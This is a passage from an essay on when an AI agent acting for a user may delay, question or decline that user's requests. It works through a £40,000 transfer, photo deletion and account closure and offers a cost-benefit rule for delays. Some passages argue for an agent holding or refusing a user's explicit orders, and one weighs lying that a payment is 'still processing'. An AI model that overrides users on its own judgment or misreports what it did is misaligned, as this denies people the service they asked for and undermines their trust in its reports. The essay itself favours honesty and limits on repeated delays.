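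An agent could refuse someone's requests because of their diagnosis. A user might mention her bipolar disorder to get help with medication reminders, then find two years later that her agent won't pay the deposit on a flat. On Appelbaum's argument, the history is relevant and the agent may use it. The Committee would object, and users would have a reason to hide their illness. A reasonable rule would let an agent use a diagnosis to delay a request only if the user had asked it to while well.

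The developer may also profit from a delay, as when a user wants to cancel the agent or move to a competitor. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) suggests holding companies that make conversational AI to a fiduciary duty, which would require them to put users' interests first, as a lawyer or trustee must do for a client. Companies could still try to keep users engaged, but only as a secondary goal. The paper concedes that a fiduciary agent might sometimes act against a user's expressed wishes, and answers that a fiduciary should be an adviser, not a moral authority. Such a duty would rule out delays that serve the company, but it would not settle when to hold the man's payment. A simpler safeguard would be for developers never to delay an order that costs them money.

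### Six responses, from acting to declining

An agent can do more than comply or refuse. *When Should an AI Act?* (2026) recommends varying the strength and form of an intervention, and letting users defer, reject or modify what the agent suggests. The six responses below are ordered roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Response | Example | What the agent must be honest about |
|---|---|---|
| Act | It sends the payment | What it did, and whether anyone can undo it |
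| Act in a reversible form | It moves photographs to the trash instead of erasing them | That they still exist, where, and until when |
| Ask about reasons | It asks what the payment is for | Whether the answer will affect what it does |
| Delay | It holds the payment until Saturday | That it is delaying, why, until when, and how to object |
| Suggest or contact a trusted person | It offers to ring his sister, or messages her if he has agreed to that | Whom it will contact, and what it will tell them |
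| Decline | It won't send the payment | That it is choosing not to, and that he can do it himself |

People may rank an agent's protective measures differently. Some would much rather have the agent refuse outright, leaving them free to use their bank's app, than have it message their sister that something is wrong.

Asking takes little time, and the agent can learn a lot from the answer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how using language models can disempower people, describes replies that direct users back to their own values, with questions such as "What matters most to you here?" The man might answer with a plan he has had for years, or with a theory about his destiny. If the agent will go ahead only after an acceptable answer, it should say so. The woman in the leaving-home case must also be free not to answer, because her partner may be able to read the conversation.

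Lying is most tempting when an agent wants to delay a request. It could tell the man that his bank is still processing the payment, and he might go to bed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses such paternalistic lies, along with deception without false statements, such as a husband swapping his sleeping pills for cough medicine to protect his wife. It considers lying wrong unless something outweighs it, and defenders of these lies say that preventing serious harm sometimes does.

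Honesty has a drawback here, because a man who knows about the delay can get around it through his bank's app. But he may need to do that in a real emergency, and if the agent lied about the delay, he wouldn't know he had to. Lying would also do lasting damage with some users who already suspect that their devices are working against them, because they would be right about the agent. And if agents sometimes lied about what they had done, the woman in the leaving-home case couldn't trust a report that her accounts were closed.

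*Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes that when an agent stops before an irreversible action, its message should describe the action, the rule that stopped it and the agent's reasoning. The message to the man might read: "I haven't sent the £40,000. I'm holding it until 10 a.m. on Saturday because it is a large payment to someone new, and you ordered it at night. You can cancel it now, ask a person to review this, or pay through your bank."

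The agent has to give its real reason for a delay. If a detector triggered the delay, a message that mentioned only the amount would be true but misleading. The agent would have to add something like "your messages tonight are unlike your usual ones, though I may be wrong about what that means." A developer that finds this too awkward to show users probably shouldn't use the detector for this purpose. *EEFA* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, includes open reasoning and admitting uncertainty among the things to score.

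Involving another person may be the most helpful option, but it also reveals the most about the user. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* defines a responsible AI intervention in a crisis as one that makes the user more ready to take a positive step and calms any intention to do harm. Offering to call the man's sister fits that definition and leaves the choice with him. Messaging her without asking him is justified only if he agreed to it beforehand or his life may be in danger, and even then the agent should normally tell him first.

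Refusing is hard paternalism if the man understands the risk and chooses voluntarily. Refusal is easier to defend when an order would hurt someone else. An agent's refusal is still milder than a bank's, because the man can pay in other ways. That is not true for a user who relies on the agent because of a disability and can't easily use the bank's app.

### When is a delay worth its cost?

A simple rule can help a developer decide which orders to delay. It needs four quantities:

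- p is the chance that the request does not reflect the person's settled wishes.
- q is the chance that a delay would then prevent the loss.
- L is the size of the loss.
- c is the cost of the delay to someone who meant the request.

If the request doesn't reflect the person's settled wishes, a delay saves L with probability q, so its average benefit is p × q × L. If the person meant it, which has probability 1 − p, the delay costs c. The agent should therefore delay when

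p × q × L > (1 − p) × c

This rule resembles what the economist Colin Camerer and his colleagues called asymmetric paternalism in *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003). They favoured policies that greatly help people who are making a mistake and place little burden on everyone else. One can also reach the rule by asking what people would agree to in advance if they didn't know whether they would be ill or merely in a hurry.

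All the inputs below are invented except p = 0.06, which is roughly the share of a good detector's alarms that would be correct. That figure is also a stand-in, since an ill person may still mean what they ask. The table uses 0.5 for q. For the transfer, L is £20,000, on the guess that the man eventually gets back half of his £40,000. In the leaving-home case, L is what the woman would lose if she closed the accounts and regretted it, and c is a crude monetary value for the danger from her partner.

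| Case | L | c | p × q × L | (1 − p) × c | Result | Delay only if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to the stranger | £20,000 | £5 | £600 | £4.70 | Delay | 0.05% |
| Streaming subscription | £20 | £5 | £0.60 | £4.70 | Act | 33% |
| Leaving home | £2,000 | £15,000 | £60 | £14,100 | Act | 94% |

Setting the two sides equal gives the last column, p = c / (c + q × L). The agent doesn't need a precise estimate of the user's state of mind in any of these cases. For the transfer, a one-in-2,000 chance that something is wrong would be enough reason to hold off. For the subscription, the agent should act unless that chance is at least one in three.

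The result for the transfer depends much more on c. Waiting until Saturday may cost most people £5 worth of annoyance, but someone buying a house could lose thousands. If one in a hundred of the people who meant the payment would lose £10,000, the average cost rises to about £105 and the agent should still delay. If one in ten would, the average is about £1,000 and the agent should act. This is a strong reason to ask what the payment is for before delaying it, because the answer can separate the house buyers from the rest.

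In the leaving-home case, the agent may not know that the woman is in danger. Suppose it receives many similar requests and can't tell which come from people like her. A delay costs £15,000 for each person in danger and £5 for anyone else who meant the request. With L still at £2,000, the agent should carry out all the requests without delay if more than about one in 250 of the people who meant them are in danger. So when an agent doesn't understand why someone wants to close accounts and delete their location history at once, it should usually carry out the request.

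### Making the loss smaller

For the depressed woman's photographs, the agent can change L itself. If losing them for good would be a £5,000 loss to her, and a delay would cost someone who meant the request £5, the two sides are £150 and £4.70, so the agent should delay.

If the agent moves the photographs to the trash instead, she has 30 days to restore them. That might be long enough for one in three people with a depressive episode of about 90 days, which lowers L to roughly £3,300 and the left side to £100. This is still more than £4.70, so the agent should delay. If it also saves a copy for a year, and only one in 50 of the people who later want their photographs fail to recover them, L falls to £100. The left side is then £3, which is below £4.70, so the agent can act tonight.

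The agent would remove the photographs from her phone and account, as she asked, and tell her that a copy exists and when it will be erased. If she wants the copy erased too, L is £5,000 again, and the agent should delay that step but do the rest. In the leaving-home case, a copy is a bad idea if the woman's partner could access it, so the agent should offer not to keep one when a user mentions that someone else has access to the account.

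### What the rule leaves out

The rule gives the right to decide a weight, c, that a large enough loss can exceed. Many people think the right counts for more than that. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes the argument that interference violates a right to autonomy whether or not its consequences are good. Followers of Kant often go further and hold that overruling an adult's decision about their own life is always wrong, a view that no value of c would express.

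A developer could include some of the indignity by raising c. If the developer treated being second-guessed by a machine as a £200 harm, the right side for the transfer would be about £193, and the agent should still delay. But the rule includes this harm only for people who meant their request. The man in the manic episode may also feel humiliated when his agent holds his money, and may remember it after he recovers.

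Averages also obscure who is helped by delays and who is harmed. Delays most help users who are ill, but they burden those who are well and behave in ways that look like illness. If the people burdened are mostly night workers, or people with a psychiatric history, the rule can do more good than harm on average and still be unfair to them. Averaging over users also leaves out other people affected by the decision. A user's wife whose savings are in the same account has an interest in the delay, and protecting her isn't paternalism.

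The rule's most serious gap appears when the man confirms the payment on Saturday. He has now had three days to reconsider, so another delay is less likely to help. But even if q falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the left side is £12 and the right side is £4.70, so under the rule the agent should delay again. Repeating this calculation could delay the payment for weeks, which would amount to a refusal. Only a limit from outside the rule can prevent this. If the agent has explained the risk, waited once and offered to involve his sister, and he still wants to pay, then on Feinberg's position the agent must send the money unless someone has better evidence than the agent has that the choice isn't his own.
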